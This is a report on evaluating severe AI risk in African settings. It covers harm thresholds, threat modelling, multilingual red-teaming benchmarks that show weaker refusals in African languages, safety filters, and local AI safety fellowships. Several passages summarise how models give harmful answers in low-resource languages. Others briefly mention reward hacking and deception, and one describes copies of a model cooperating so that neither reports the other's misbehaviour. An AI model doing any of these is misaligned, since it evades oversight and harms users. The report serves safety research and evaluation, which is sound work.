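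The 5% rule has its own difficulties. A bank fraud that cost São Tomé and Príncipe $41 million would count as severe, while a fraud that cost Kenya $6 billion would not, although the Kenyan loss might push far more people into poverty. An attack that cost each of ten neighbouring countries 4% of GDP would fall below the threshold in all of them. The rule also adjusts the financial threshold to the size of the country but leaves the number of deaths fixed, even though two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of São Tomé's population and a very small share of Nigeria's.

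California's $1 billion threshold is stricter than the 5% rule for any country with a GDP above $20 billion, and Kenya's is well above that. The two are not quite comparable, because California counts only property damage from a single incident. Using the 5% rule to correct the law makes the most difference in the smallest economies, but using it to correct the companies' thresholds makes a large difference everywhere in Africa.

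Ireri and colleagues want frontier developers to adopt relative thresholds of this kind. A developer applying the lowest one literally would have to treat any model that could help cause a $41 million loss as severely dangerous, and many ordinary hacking tools might meet that threshold. A more practical approach would be to use the relative threshold to decide what to study in a particular country, and a common standard to decide whether to release a model.

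### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Whether a danger becomes a disaster depends on where it appears. Ireri and colleagues break this down into hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (the weakness that lets the danger do harm), and exposure (how much people and systems come into contact with it).

Ireri and colleagues use malaria as an example. Between 1955 and 1966 the World Health Organization ran a global campaign to eradicate the disease, using much the same approach everywhere. It succeeded in many regions and failed in others, including Africa. The parasite was a hazard everywhere, but African health systems were weaker and still had to treat existing patients while the money went to eradication. Many more people were also exposed, because malaria was present in large areas with little health care. Ireri and colleagues suggest that the campaign focused too much on the hazard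 and that controlling the disease might have worked better in such places than trying to eliminate it.

The analogy with AI is fairly good. A company that tests only what its model can do studies the hazard but leaves out the local weaknesses that Orembo stresses.

Exposure is the least clear of the three terms. In the malaria example it includes the lack of health infrastructure, which is also counted as vulnerability. Evaluators will get clearer results if they use exposure only for the number of people within reach of the hazard, and record separately how well those people can cope.

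### Two filters

Many harms involve AI in some way, so Ireri and colleagues add two conditions before they call a risk severe. The harm must be one that would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI, and it must happen suddenly.

The condition about cause comes from the "but-for" test that courts use to decide liability. It keeps evaluators from blaming a model for a famine that would have happened anyway, but it gives odd results when a disaster is already large. Suppose the threshold is 2,000 deaths, and a militia that would have killed 1,500 people uses a model to plan its attacks and kills 2,500. The case counts because the model took the total over the threshold. If the militia would have killed 2,500 people without the model and killed 3,500 with it, the model added the same 1,000 deaths, but the case doesn't count because the total would have passed the threshold anyway.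 The test would be fairer if it compared only the extra deaths with the threshold, although then neither case would count unless the threshold were lower.

The condition about time excludes harm that builds up gradually. Ireri and colleagues give 1,000 deaths over a decade as an example of harm to study as a social effect of AI. They think slow harm is easier to manage and needs other methods. That may be true of a single hospital's errors, but it is doubtful for unemployment or the capture of a state by its security services, which can become harder to reverse the longer they last. The condition would exclude many of the structural risks in the earlier debate.

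They also concede that starting from known disasters and asking where AI could make them worse can't reveal a kind of harm with no precedent. An African institute that used only this method would be well prepared for an AI-assisted epidemic or massacre but might overlook a new kind of danger.

### How to work out what might go wrong

Before testing a model, evaluators need an account of who or what could cause the harm, and by what steps. This is called threat modelling, and it goes back to military planning in the Second World War. Ireri and colleagues describe four methods:

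- **Reference class forecasting** starts from what usually happened in similar cases. If 4 of 40 past blackouts in a region had caused mass deaths (invented figures), the starting estimate for the next one would be 10%, and the evaluator would then adjust it for whatever AI changes. This restrains optimism, but it works badly when records are poor or the technology is new.
- **Structured expert elicitation** asks specialists for probabilities and gives more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues suggest a hybrid form that splits the question. AI experts might put the chance that a model can give an attacker useful help at 20%, and local health officials might put the chance that such an attack would then kill thousands at 5%. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1%.
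- **Scenario planning** sets out several plausible futures and checks whether a policy would work in each. It needs no probabilities, which makes it cheap, and also means that it can't tell a ministry which future to prepare for first.
- **System-theoretic process analysis** treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst draws the loop that connects the model, the people who supervise it, the sensors and the regulator, and asks how each link could fail. A power cut, for example, might disable an alarm at the moment when the supervisor can't get online.

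They then match methods to conditions that are common in African countries.

| Condition | Suggested method | Main adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce money and staff | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Begin with desk research and go deeper only on the gravest risks |
| Poor connectivity | Scenario planning | Trace harm that reaches offline people by radio, text message or word of mouth |
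| Thin technical expertise | Hybrid expert elicitation | Take technical estimates from AI specialists abroad and the rest from local experts |
| Weak state capacity | System-theoretic process analysis | Include the chance that the state will fail to act on a warning |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several techniques and include local grievances and foreign support for armed groups |

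The table's most useful advice is on connectivity, because it is easy to overlook that AI can harm people in a village without internet access. A party official in the capital can use a model to write false reports of an attack and have a radio presenter read them to listeners who have no way to check them.

Matching methods to conditions works less well for a country with several of these problems at once, as many conflict zones have. System-theoretic analysis suits a weak state because it looks for gaps in control, but Ireri and colleagues say it takes considerable resources and a good knowledge of the system, so a health ministry with three analysts can't choose it just because the state is weak. The method for conflict is a fifth one that mixes several techniques, and the paper explains it only briefly. Most African teams would probably begin with the two cheapest methods. Ireri and colleagues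 write that these can be done "at minimal cost without scientific rigor", so the results are better used to choose what to test than to estimate risk.

### A worked case: AI in clinics

Suppose 1,000 clinics use a frontier model to advise nurses on patients with fever. The figures that follow are invented, and the Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme may work differently. Each clinic sees 40 such patients a day, and after a software update the model gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of cases, or 200 a day across all the clinics. One in ten patients treated on that advice dies or is seriously injured.

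| | Well-resourced clinics | Clinics with few staff and unreliable power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad advice that staff catch | 80% | 40% |
| Patients treated on bad advice each day | 40 | 120 |
| Deaths and grave injuries each day | 4 | 12 |
| Days before anyone notices the pattern | 7 | 90 |
| Total deaths and grave injuries | 28 | 1,080 |

The hazard and the number of exposed patients are the same, but the harm is almost 40 times greater in the weaker system. Fewer checks by staff account for a factor of three, and slower detection for a factor of about thirteen. In this example, a ministry with limited money would save more lives by collecting reports from clinics quickly than by training nurses to question the model.

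The total of 1,080 falls short of "thousands", though 12 a day comes to about 250 in three weeks, which may satisfy the two-tier definition. The but-for test makes the case harder to classify, because nurses without the model would also make mistakes. If those mistakes would have killed or gravely injured nine patients a day, the model adds only three a day, or 270 over the whole period. The model might also save more patients in its other consultations than it harms.

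The case will probably also fail the suddenness test. Twelve casualties a day across 1,000 clinics is one per clinic about every 83 days, so no nurse would see anything unusual. Because the errors are scattered, they go on for three months and don't look like a sudden disaster. The filter would therefore leave one of the more likely ways for a medical model to kill a thousand people to another research programme, which may not exist.

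By contrast, a model's error in an epidemic could cause harm large and sudden enough to count as severe. Suppose that the model mistakes the first cases of a haemorrhagic fever for malaria, and that infections double every ten days. If health officials would otherwise have stepped in at 50 infections, a delay of 60 days allows six doublings, to 3,200 infections. Whether the model is responsible for that harm depends on whether a nurse without it would have recognised the disease sooner, which is a question for doctors who have worked in outbreaks.

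Researchers could write case notes for a cluster of unusual fevers, in the languages and shorthand that local nurses use and without laboratory results, and count how often a model recommends an urgent report. They could repeat the test with the connection dropping halfway through. Researchers using system-theoretic analysis would also add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model or the nurse, such as an automatic alert to the district office when fever cases rise above their usual level.

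### Does Africa create new kinds of misalignment?

In the clinic case, a person relies on a faulty tool. Ireri and colleagues separately ask whether African conditions could produce a new kind of misalignment. After going through the elements of training, they conclude that these conditions are more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere than to create a new kind.

1. Developers use the same mathematics everywhere to adjust a model towards a higher score. A model that learns to raise its score by a trick, which researchers call reward hacking, can do so in any country.
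2. Models in Africa have the same basic designs as models elsewhere, and so the same tendencies to learn one pattern before another. A model may learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training, and its developers may not notice until the two come apart.
3. African data does differ. But Ireri and colleagues regard all human data as samples from one broad range of human behaviour, so a model that fails on African data has failed to generalise, which is a problem everywhere.

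A triage model trained in hospitals where doctors order blood tests for the sickest patients could learn to treat a blood test as the sign of serious illness. The model would do well in those hospitals, but the same flaw, present from the start, would lead it to send dying patients home from a clinic with no laboratory.

The data argument is partly true by definition. If any failure caused by unfamiliar data counts as universal, no evidence from Africa could show a distinct kind of failure. This matters little in practice, because the conclusion still supports testing in African conditions. It also gives developers a selfish reason to pay for the tests, because the flaws they find could appear elsewhere. One of the paper's examples, in which people design toxic agents using a model that fails to apply its safety rules in every language, is mainly a case of misuse, whatever the model's own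 goals.

### Safety tests in African languages

Researchers have more evidence about language than about any other part of the portability problem. Developers mainly use English when they train models to refuse dangerous requests, and several groups have tested whether models still refuse when the requests are translated.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers seven African languages, with 986 prompts in most of them. Some prompts were translated from an existing English set, and others were written about African institutions and places. GPT-4.1 classified each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer, or an answer that missed the point. The table shows results for some of the sixteen models, with the African-language figures averaged over six languages.

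| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 79.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
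| DeepSeek 3.2 | 83.0% | 61.1% | 11.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of sixteen | 78.1% | 62.7% | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell by 15.4 points on average, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4. About nine-tenths of the lost refusals became answers that did not address the question, usually because the model had not understood it. Reporting only the fall in refusals would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger, while reporting only harmful answers would miss how badly the models work in these languages. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in African languages as in English, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave them less often in African languages.

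Akinode and colleagues also report that prompts about African settings produce more harmful answers than plain translations, and they conclude that translated tests underestimate the risk. The effect isn't mainly about language. When they rewrote the English set to refer to African places and institutions, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were harmful rose from 3% to 23% in English and from 9% to 24% in Swahili. The model found the rewritten requests harder to recognise as harmful in any language, so a team with no translators could find much of the problem by testing in English with local details.

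*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) directly checked whether models understood the harmful requests they were given. It put 400 requests to six mostly older or smaller models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers scored 2,160 of the answers, a 30% sample. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to 1% of the Yoruba requests, but it understood only 8% of them, so the low rate is weak evidence of safety. Llama 3.3 70B refused 38% of the English requests and none of the Yoruba ones. It understood 31% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 31%, so it may have complied with nearly everything it understood. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 6%, which shows that a model can be both competent and fairly safe in Yoruba.

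Some of the scores are hard to accept. Annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood 72% of requests in Yoruba but only 50% in English. They also recorded Gemini as refusing 69% of English requests and being helpful on 48%, although the scoring rules gave every refusal a zero for helpfulness. At least some scorers must have applied the rules differently, so small gaps between models mean little. The broad finding about comprehension is more reliable because it agrees with the results of Akinode and colleagues.

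Anyanwu and colleagues write that a model hasn't handled a request safely if it didn't understand it. That is right when a patient asks about an overdose, but too strict when someone seeks help with a weapon, since confusion stops the attack as well as a refusal would. This protection disappears as models improve. Akinode and colleagues found an example in Amharic, using prompts written by African authors. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the share of off-target answers fell from about 50% to 27%, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. A developer who teaches a model a new language therefore needs to teach it to refuse in that language at the same time.

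The largest set of tests, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), came in October 2026 and covered ten African languages, from Amharic to Wolof, with about 2,000 prompts for each. Grok 3 wrote scenarios for particular countries, each with two harmless and two harmful requests. Native speakers judged the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected machine translations. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the answers of ten models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 96.7 in African languages, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2.

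The top score deserves some caution because the judge and the winner come from the same developer, but the pattern fits the other results. The strongest recent models lose little safety in African languages, while small models that anyone can download lose a lot. Ireri and colleagues restrict severe AI risk to frontier models, which leaves out the models with the widest language gap. But clinics and schools with little money may well choose those cheaper models, and excluding the models from the definition does not reduce the harm they cause.

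### Filters, and the models that grade them

Researchers usually grade the filters that block dangerous requests and answers with an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall *R* (the share of harmful items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of the specialised filters they tested scored 53.1% or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages. Half of the requests were harmful, so this is little better than guessing at random. Even the best general models scored below 60% at identifying which of ten kinds of harm a request involved.

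*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters can apply local rules. It started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including nurses, lawyers and religious leaders, had written for a Google project. GPT-5 turned each question into a short set of rules, other models wrote conversations that obeyed or broke the rules, and fifteen models had to identify which conversations broke them. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 98.4% with everything in English, 83.1% with the conversation in an African language, and 80.6% with the rules translated too. Size alone evidently does not help, since an OpenAI filter with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, fell from 95.1% to 52.0%, while the 20-billion version fell only to 78.3%.

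The last step may partly measure bad translation. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. The Igbo rules averaged 42.6 out of 100 on an automatic measure of translation quality before Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the weakest translations. For most models, rules in English worked better even when the conversation was in an African language. A ministry that wants a chatbot to follow national rules may get better results by writing them in English for now.

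Not every test finds that models are less safe in African languages. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three models on 60 requests about Nigerian forms of fraud, violence and political manipulation, in several wordings and in both English and Hausa. GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45.4% of the English prompts and 30.8% of the Hausa ones. Claude 4.5 Opus did better in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%), and Gemini 3 Pro was about the same in both (27.9% in Hausa and 25.4% in English). With 240 prompts per language, only GPT-5.1's difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Said and Sani attribute Claude's result to refusals prompted by uncertainty, which is plausible, but they do not test it.

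All these studies except the one on Yoruba and Pidgin use models to grade at least some of the results, which may be their greatest weakness. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language check 1,500 answers. GPT-4.1's grades matched the human majority on 80% of the Swahili answers but only 57% of the Amharic ones. Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 were only slightly better overall, at about 70% and 68%. With so much disagreement, we can learn almost nothing from a difference of two or three points between models in Amharic.

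### From ordinary harms to severe ones

The language tests mostly cover hate speech, fraud, false news and stereotypes. Some include requests about dangerous acts, but none assesses whether an answer could lead to thousands of deaths, and none simulates a power cut or an overstretched clinic. They do part of what Ireri and colleagues ask for. Apart from the institute network's joint tests, published work on severe harm in African conditions is almost entirely proposals.

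*Can Large Language Models Design Biological Weapons?* (2025) reports that Moremi Bio Agent, a drug-design system from Ghana, could also propose toxic substances when its safety guardrails were off. The researchers assessed these substances by computer, so the study doesn't show that anybody could make them or that they would work as predicted. It provides even less evidence about what an ordinary user could obtain with the guardrails on. It does show that an African developer can have a dual-use system of its own. African governments could require such developers to test their systems before release.

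### Testing on a small budget

Ireri and colleagues recommend free software first. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lets researchers build a test that others can repeat, and Control Arena does something similar for systems that act on their own. Researchers still have to supply the language data and realistic conditions, which are the hard part in most African countries.

Access to the models also costs money. Ireri and colleagues say that a project needing 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) at $10 per million could cost $6,000 a month. But 50 million tokens at that price would cost $500, so $6,000 would cover a year of using that many each month. The real cost depends on how many models and languages a team tests, but it may be lower than they suggest. Buying hardware costs more. They estimate $4,500 to $9,000 for a machine that can run a mid-sized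 open model, and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for one that can run the largest.

They suggest several ways to save:

- A cheap model can sort the easy cases and pass the difficult ones to an expensive model.
- Researchers can compress an open model by storing its numbers less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 at 4 bits, which brings it within reach of much cheaper machines.
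- Several institutions can share a cluster of chips.
- Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer research grants of computing time.
- Where local data is missing, a frontier model can write realistic scenarios.

The language tests show problems with this advice. A cheap model that misreads Amharic will not identify which Amharic cases are difficult, so native speakers have to check a sample, and their time may cost more than the computing. Compression can change how a model behaves, so testing the small version gives only indirect evidence about the original. Grants from developers leave testers dependent on the companies they are testing. Azime and colleagues found that some models refused to write invented scenarios about sensitive subjects, which is partly why they chose Grok 3.

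Tight budgets have already affected the published results. Azime and colleagues tried one wording of each classification task on the paid models instead of averaging five, and scored refusals for only some models. Anyanwu and colleagues gave cost as one reason for testing only six models. Ireri and colleagues warn that a careful local study may finish after the ministry has bought the system, so a quick test with known flaws can be more useful than a good one that arrives late.

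A cheap filter may be the most immediately useful product of this work. Azime and colleagues trained one with about 270 million parameters on their own data. It performed competitively with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times its size, in sorting requests in ten African languages. A small team could run it on modest hardware without paying a developer for each request, and correct it as native speakers found its mistakes. It would catch abuse and fraud far more reliably than it would catch expert questions about pathogens, which it hasn't been specially trained to detect.

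## Fellowships and research groups based in Africa

Much of the African research on severe AI risk comes from a few small groups in Nairobi and Cape Town. They teach students and recent graduates the subject and pay some of them to do research for a few months. Most of their money comes from donors in rich countries, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. Volunteers run cheaper courses in East Africa and Nigeria. By contrast, Canadian and British aid pays for the University of Cape Town's hub on AI safety, which mostly researches present harms.

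### The ILINA Program in Nairobi

ILINA trains young Africans to do research on AI safety. Cecil Abungu, a lead author of the CIGI paper on highly capable AI, coordinates it while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge. ILINA had already run a seminar and a fellowship for two years when it called for applicants (ILINA Program, 2024), so it probably began in 2022.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, recommended a grant of $294,000 to Abungu for a fellowship on "effective altruism and longtermism". Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. The fellowship was for undergraduates and recent graduates in Anglophone Africa. Open Philanthropy does not name ILINA in describing the grant, but the description fits ILINA closely.

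ILINA's 2024 round began with a twelve-week seminar, in person in Nairobi or online. Fellows then spent about twelve weeks on a mentored project in AI governance, technical alignment, pandemics or animal welfare, working at least twenty hours a week for $3,500. By 2026 ILINA was offering $5,000 and had two tracks, one in governance for people from the social sciences or humanities and one for people who can program in Python. *Junior Research Fellowship*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism website, gives August to November as the project period.

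ILINA's stipend would rise from $3,500 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2026, mostly to cover a longer project. At twenty hours a week, fellows earned about $14.60 an hour for 240 hours in 2024 and would earn about $14.70 an hour for 340 hours in 2026. ILINA has appealed on Manifund, a website where donors choose which projects to fund, for enough money to pay $12,000, in line with other fellowships on existential risk. That would be about $35 an hour on the 2026 timetable. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, the amount needed for six stipends and some travel.

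ILINA's research questions have moved closer to ordinary policy. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited proposals on preventing large biological attacks and on using existing law to prevent catastrophe. Another of its questions was how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI. That question assumes that they should be more concerned, which is disputed, and would be hard to answer for a fellow who thought their current priorities were right.

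The word "existential" does not appear in ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, the list for 2026. Its seven areas are:

- AI policy for African governments, including advice based on evaluation results
- the effect of European AI law on Global South countries that borrow from it
- legal protection for whistleblowers
- tests of misuse, such as manipulation, biological and chemical hazards, surveillance and censorship
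- threat modelling of harms that would not occur without frontier AI
- the regulation of AI agents
- the application of existing law, especially liability, to large-scale harm

The whistleblower project shows how lawyers can contribute. California's SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives, but by far the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, and other experts may reject the engineer's estimate. ILINA wants fellows to work out how a court should decide whether such a risk is material and whether the engineer's belief is reasonable.

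ILINA says its alumni have gone on to the GovAI research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme at Animal Advocacy Africa, but it gives no numbers. *The Crew*, the staff page of the space-policy group ASLI, lists Elvis Cosmos, a 2023 fellow who now works on space law. Gathoni Ireri's contributor profile at Tech Policy Press describes her as a junior research scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative. She is the lead author of the paper on Africa-centric evaluations.

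ashioyajotham, a paid 2026 ILINA fellow, is testing whether a safety technique carries over to Swahili. In *Now* (2026), he describes "runtime safety governors", which change a model's internal activity while it runs to detect and correct deception. He also does research for Amnesty International Kenya and has a role in a developers' group.

ILINA's home page links to two essays at Brookings and two pieces at CIGI. With the evaluation paper and Abungu's 2023 paper on "apparent bystanders", that makes six publications. The second CIGI piece, *Global South countries have no choice but to care about advanced AI*, seems from its title to make the same argument as the first, so the six may amount to only five separate works.

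### AI Safety South Africa

AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, concentrates more on technical work. On its fundraising page, *AI Safety South Africa*, the group says it aims to develop talent in Southern Africa for "AI risk preparedness". Leo Hyams founded and directs the group. According to its Manifund appeal, it received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on making evaluations more scientific.

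The group has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Hyams led a team of four that completed four bounties for the British institute, which pays outsiders to develop tests and tools for AI agents. He is the lead author of *Precursors, Proxies and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a workshop paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than the conference's main papers. Judging by its title, the paper seems to look for early signs that a model will manage long tasks, which would suit a small team because long tests are expensive.

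Some of this research happens outside working hours. In *About*, du Toit describes working with Hyams on precursors to dangerous capabilities while employed as a machine-learning engineer in Cape Town.

Hyams says he has helped at least ten people decide to move their careers into AI safety, including an engineer at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and a fellow at MATS, a research training programme. Some of them might have made the move anyway.

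Condor Camp South Africa brought together 24 people in November 2024. Its organisers reported on Manifund that about eight participants applied for entry-level positions, and two got past the early stages. Six worked on building local AI safety activity, including the first university groups, at the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two took part in evaluations for the British institute.

The camp also surveyed participants before and after. The number who worried that they knew too little fell from 15 to 8, while the number who worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. These figures are approximate, since the percentages imply 25 respondents and the camp had 24 participants. Still, participants seem to have learned more about the field's work and how few paid jobs it offers.

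### Two international fellowships in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship from January to April 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the program had 10 fellows and accepted about 1% of applicants. The foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, provided funding and research oversight. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also provided funding, and the cloud company Lambda supplied computing.

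Fellows received $3,000 a month, plus accommodation, workday meals and travel support. The full cost was about $20,500 per fellow. The organisers considered 12 to 15 fellows ideal, and *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, but at the time of the Manifund appeal the organisers had money for only six.

Akash Kundu studied whether AI agents cooperate more readily with agents they take to be similar to themselves. A standard game shows why they might. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. An agent that exploits a cooperative partner gets 5, and the partner gets nothing. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* on average, and exploiting the other is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperation pays when

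3*p* > *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/7 ≈ 71%.

Copies of the same model may well exceed that threshold. This would help if they were negotiating on behalf of two users, but would be dangerous if one copy were supposed to report the other's misbehaviour.

Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. Omer Ebead presented a way to test whether agents share private information with each other at the right times. The fellowship brought an international research programme to Cape Town, and none of these projects is about Africa in particular.

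The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a joint workshop with AI Safety South Africa in March 2026. The lab's Gray Manicom presented work on using interpretability to adapt models to African contexts. His colleagues Willem Fourie and Isabel Ray presented a framework that would split a reward model's single score into separate moral components. An auditor could then see, for example, whether an answer scored well for honesty or for politeness.

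The second international programme was due to run in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026), which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, planned to host about 20 people. The fellowship is aimed at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy, and offered $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. PIBBSS had helped run the cooperative AI fellowship, and counted more than 73 alumni of its earlier rounds elsewhere, some of whom work at Anthropic, Google and the British institute.

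### Volunteer groups

AI Safety East Africa offers introductory training without any of this money, and its founders paid the expenses themselves. Its organisers wrote on Manifund that more than 150 people applied in 2025. They admitted 40 in four cohorts, and 22 finished with certificates in technical AI safety or AI governance. The organisers name six countries but elsewhere count seven. Facilitators came from Kenya, Nigeria and Sudan.

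They then asked for between $500 and $5,000 to keep the group running and help learners finish their projects. Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* shows that the appeal had raised nothing with 29 days left before it closed on 28 February 2026. Even the full $5,000 was less than a quarter of the cost of one cooperative AI fellow. An introductory course is no substitute for three months of supervised research, but covering part of the cost of an eleventh fellow in Cape Town was probably not the best use of the next $5,000.

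Nigeria has at least two similarly named efforts, and it is unclear whether they are connected. AI Safety Nigeria has taught courses on AI governance and catastrophic risk to researchers, policymakers and practitioners. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, which dates from 2025, offers a free four-week online course and help with applications to fellowships abroad. It planned hubs at four to six universities in its first year and was still seeking funding for that year. It does not report how many students it has taught. AI Safety Zambia, which dates from 2026, is at an earlier stage and lists its research and testing roles as "coming soon".

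The Centre for African AI Risk and Governance exists mainly as a proposal. Alex Hakuzimana, a Rwandan-trained doctor and health economist, asked for $27,800 on Manifund to start it. The money would cover six months of his living costs, a trip to a conference in New York and two subscriptions. He argues that no African institution has frontier AI safety as its primary mandate. ILINA is close to a counterexample, but it is a research programme and does not advise governments on the scale he proposes.

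I would not count the Equiano Institute or the Centre for AI Security and Access as active African programmes. The Org's directory entry *AI Research and Policy* describes an Equiano team working on AI governance for Africa and the Global South. Joanna Wiaterek gave the institute as her affiliation on the 2025 white paper by Segun and colleagues, but it is uncertain whether the institute was still active in 2026. The *Centre for AI Security and Access* works on sharing the benefits of advanced AI without weakening security. Its subject matters to African governments, but it does not present itself as an African organisation.

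### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched their hub on 28 September 2025 (Julius 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Jonathan Shock, a mathematician who directs the university's AI Initiative, leads the hub with Rachel Adams. Canada's IDRC and the British foreign ministry fund it through their AI for Development (AI4D) programme. IDRC describes the hub as the programme's twelfth lab in sub-Saharan Africa and the first devoted to policy and governance.

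Unlike a short fellowship, a university hub can offer students a degree that employers recognise even if they leave AI safety. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists research places for 15 honours students (in South Africa, a fourth year after a first degree), 4 master's students and 1 doctoral student. The hub also plans courses in technical AI safety, red-teaming workshops, and training in AI diplomacy for officials.

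The hub's priorities are close to those of African governments. At the launch, Shock said that global safety work had concentrated on existential risks and paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and jobs in African societies. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers does not support the claim about existential risks, but the claim about African societies is easier to accept. In the keynote, Chinasa Okolo asked how many frameworks tested AI systems in African languages, and several such tests appeared in the following year.

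One of the hub's main projects concerns harm to women and girls. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to classify gendered AI harms and keep a register of them. The register could supply some of the counts missing from Orembo's argument about deployment risks if the hub explains how it collects cases. A register built from volunteers' reports would show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are. The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* also lists small disinformation detectors in African languages and red-teaming methods for African-trained AI systems.

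| | ILINA, 2026 | African Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | severe misuse, AI agents, liability, African AI policy | disinformation, gendered harms, surveillance, labour |
| Methods | legal analysis, threat modelling, misuse tests | community research, detection tools, red-teaming |
| People | fellows across Africa, working remotely | mainly students at one university |
| Money | private donors, mostly foreign | Canadian and British aid |

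The two groups' agendas overlap more than you would expect from their funding. ILINA's misuse tests include surveillance, censorship and manipulation, and both groups want to advise African governments. Ireri works for both ILINA and the university, and Abungu and Shock both helped write the white paper. The clearest difference is that ILINA's list includes biological weapons and large-scale liability.

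British public money also supports both kinds of work. The foreign ministry helps pay for the hub, while the AI Security Institute, in another department, funds evaluation research at AI Safety South Africa. At least in Cape Town, frontier safety research has not stopped donors from funding work on present harms under the name of safety. But this is only one city, and nobody knows whether the hub would have received more money without the other work.

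The Global Center's ethics and governance courses reach many more people than any of the frontier safety groups do. The Center says it has trained more than 150 researchers, policymakers and innovators, and that a free online course planned for 200 people drew over 1,000 registrants. Registering takes a few minutes, so the 1,000 figure is better evidence of interest than of training.

### Numbers, money and published work

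| Group or programme | People | Money | Stated focus | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | no total given | $294,000 grant to its coordinator; $5,000 per fellow in 2026 | AI safety research and action by Africans | five or six papers and essays |
| AI Safety South Africa | two courses of more than 100 | $117,000 and $134,000 | AI risk preparedness | one workshop paper |
| Condor Camp South Africa | 24 | no amount given | careers in AI safety | none reported |
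| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | 10 | about $20,500 per fellow | cooperation involving AI | research posters |
| PIBBSS winter fellowship | about 20 planned | $3,000 a month per fellow | AI safety drawing on other disciplines | too early |
| AI Safety East Africa | 40 started, 22 finished | no outside funding by early 2026 | introductory safety and governance | projects unfinished |
| AI Safety Hub Nigeria | no total given | seeking first-year funding | routes into global AI safety | explanatory posts |
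| African Hub | 20 student places | aid funding, no amount given | safety, peace and security in Africa | one paper shared with ILINA |

The published work amounts to perhaps seven papers and essays since 2023. That count excludes the white paper by Segun and colleagues, which appeared in August 2025, before the hub's launch, and belongs mainly to the Global Center. It also leaves out papers that former fellows published elsewhere, and Hyams mentions alumni with papers at the large AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI. The number is still small compared with the volume of announcements, launches and calls for applications.

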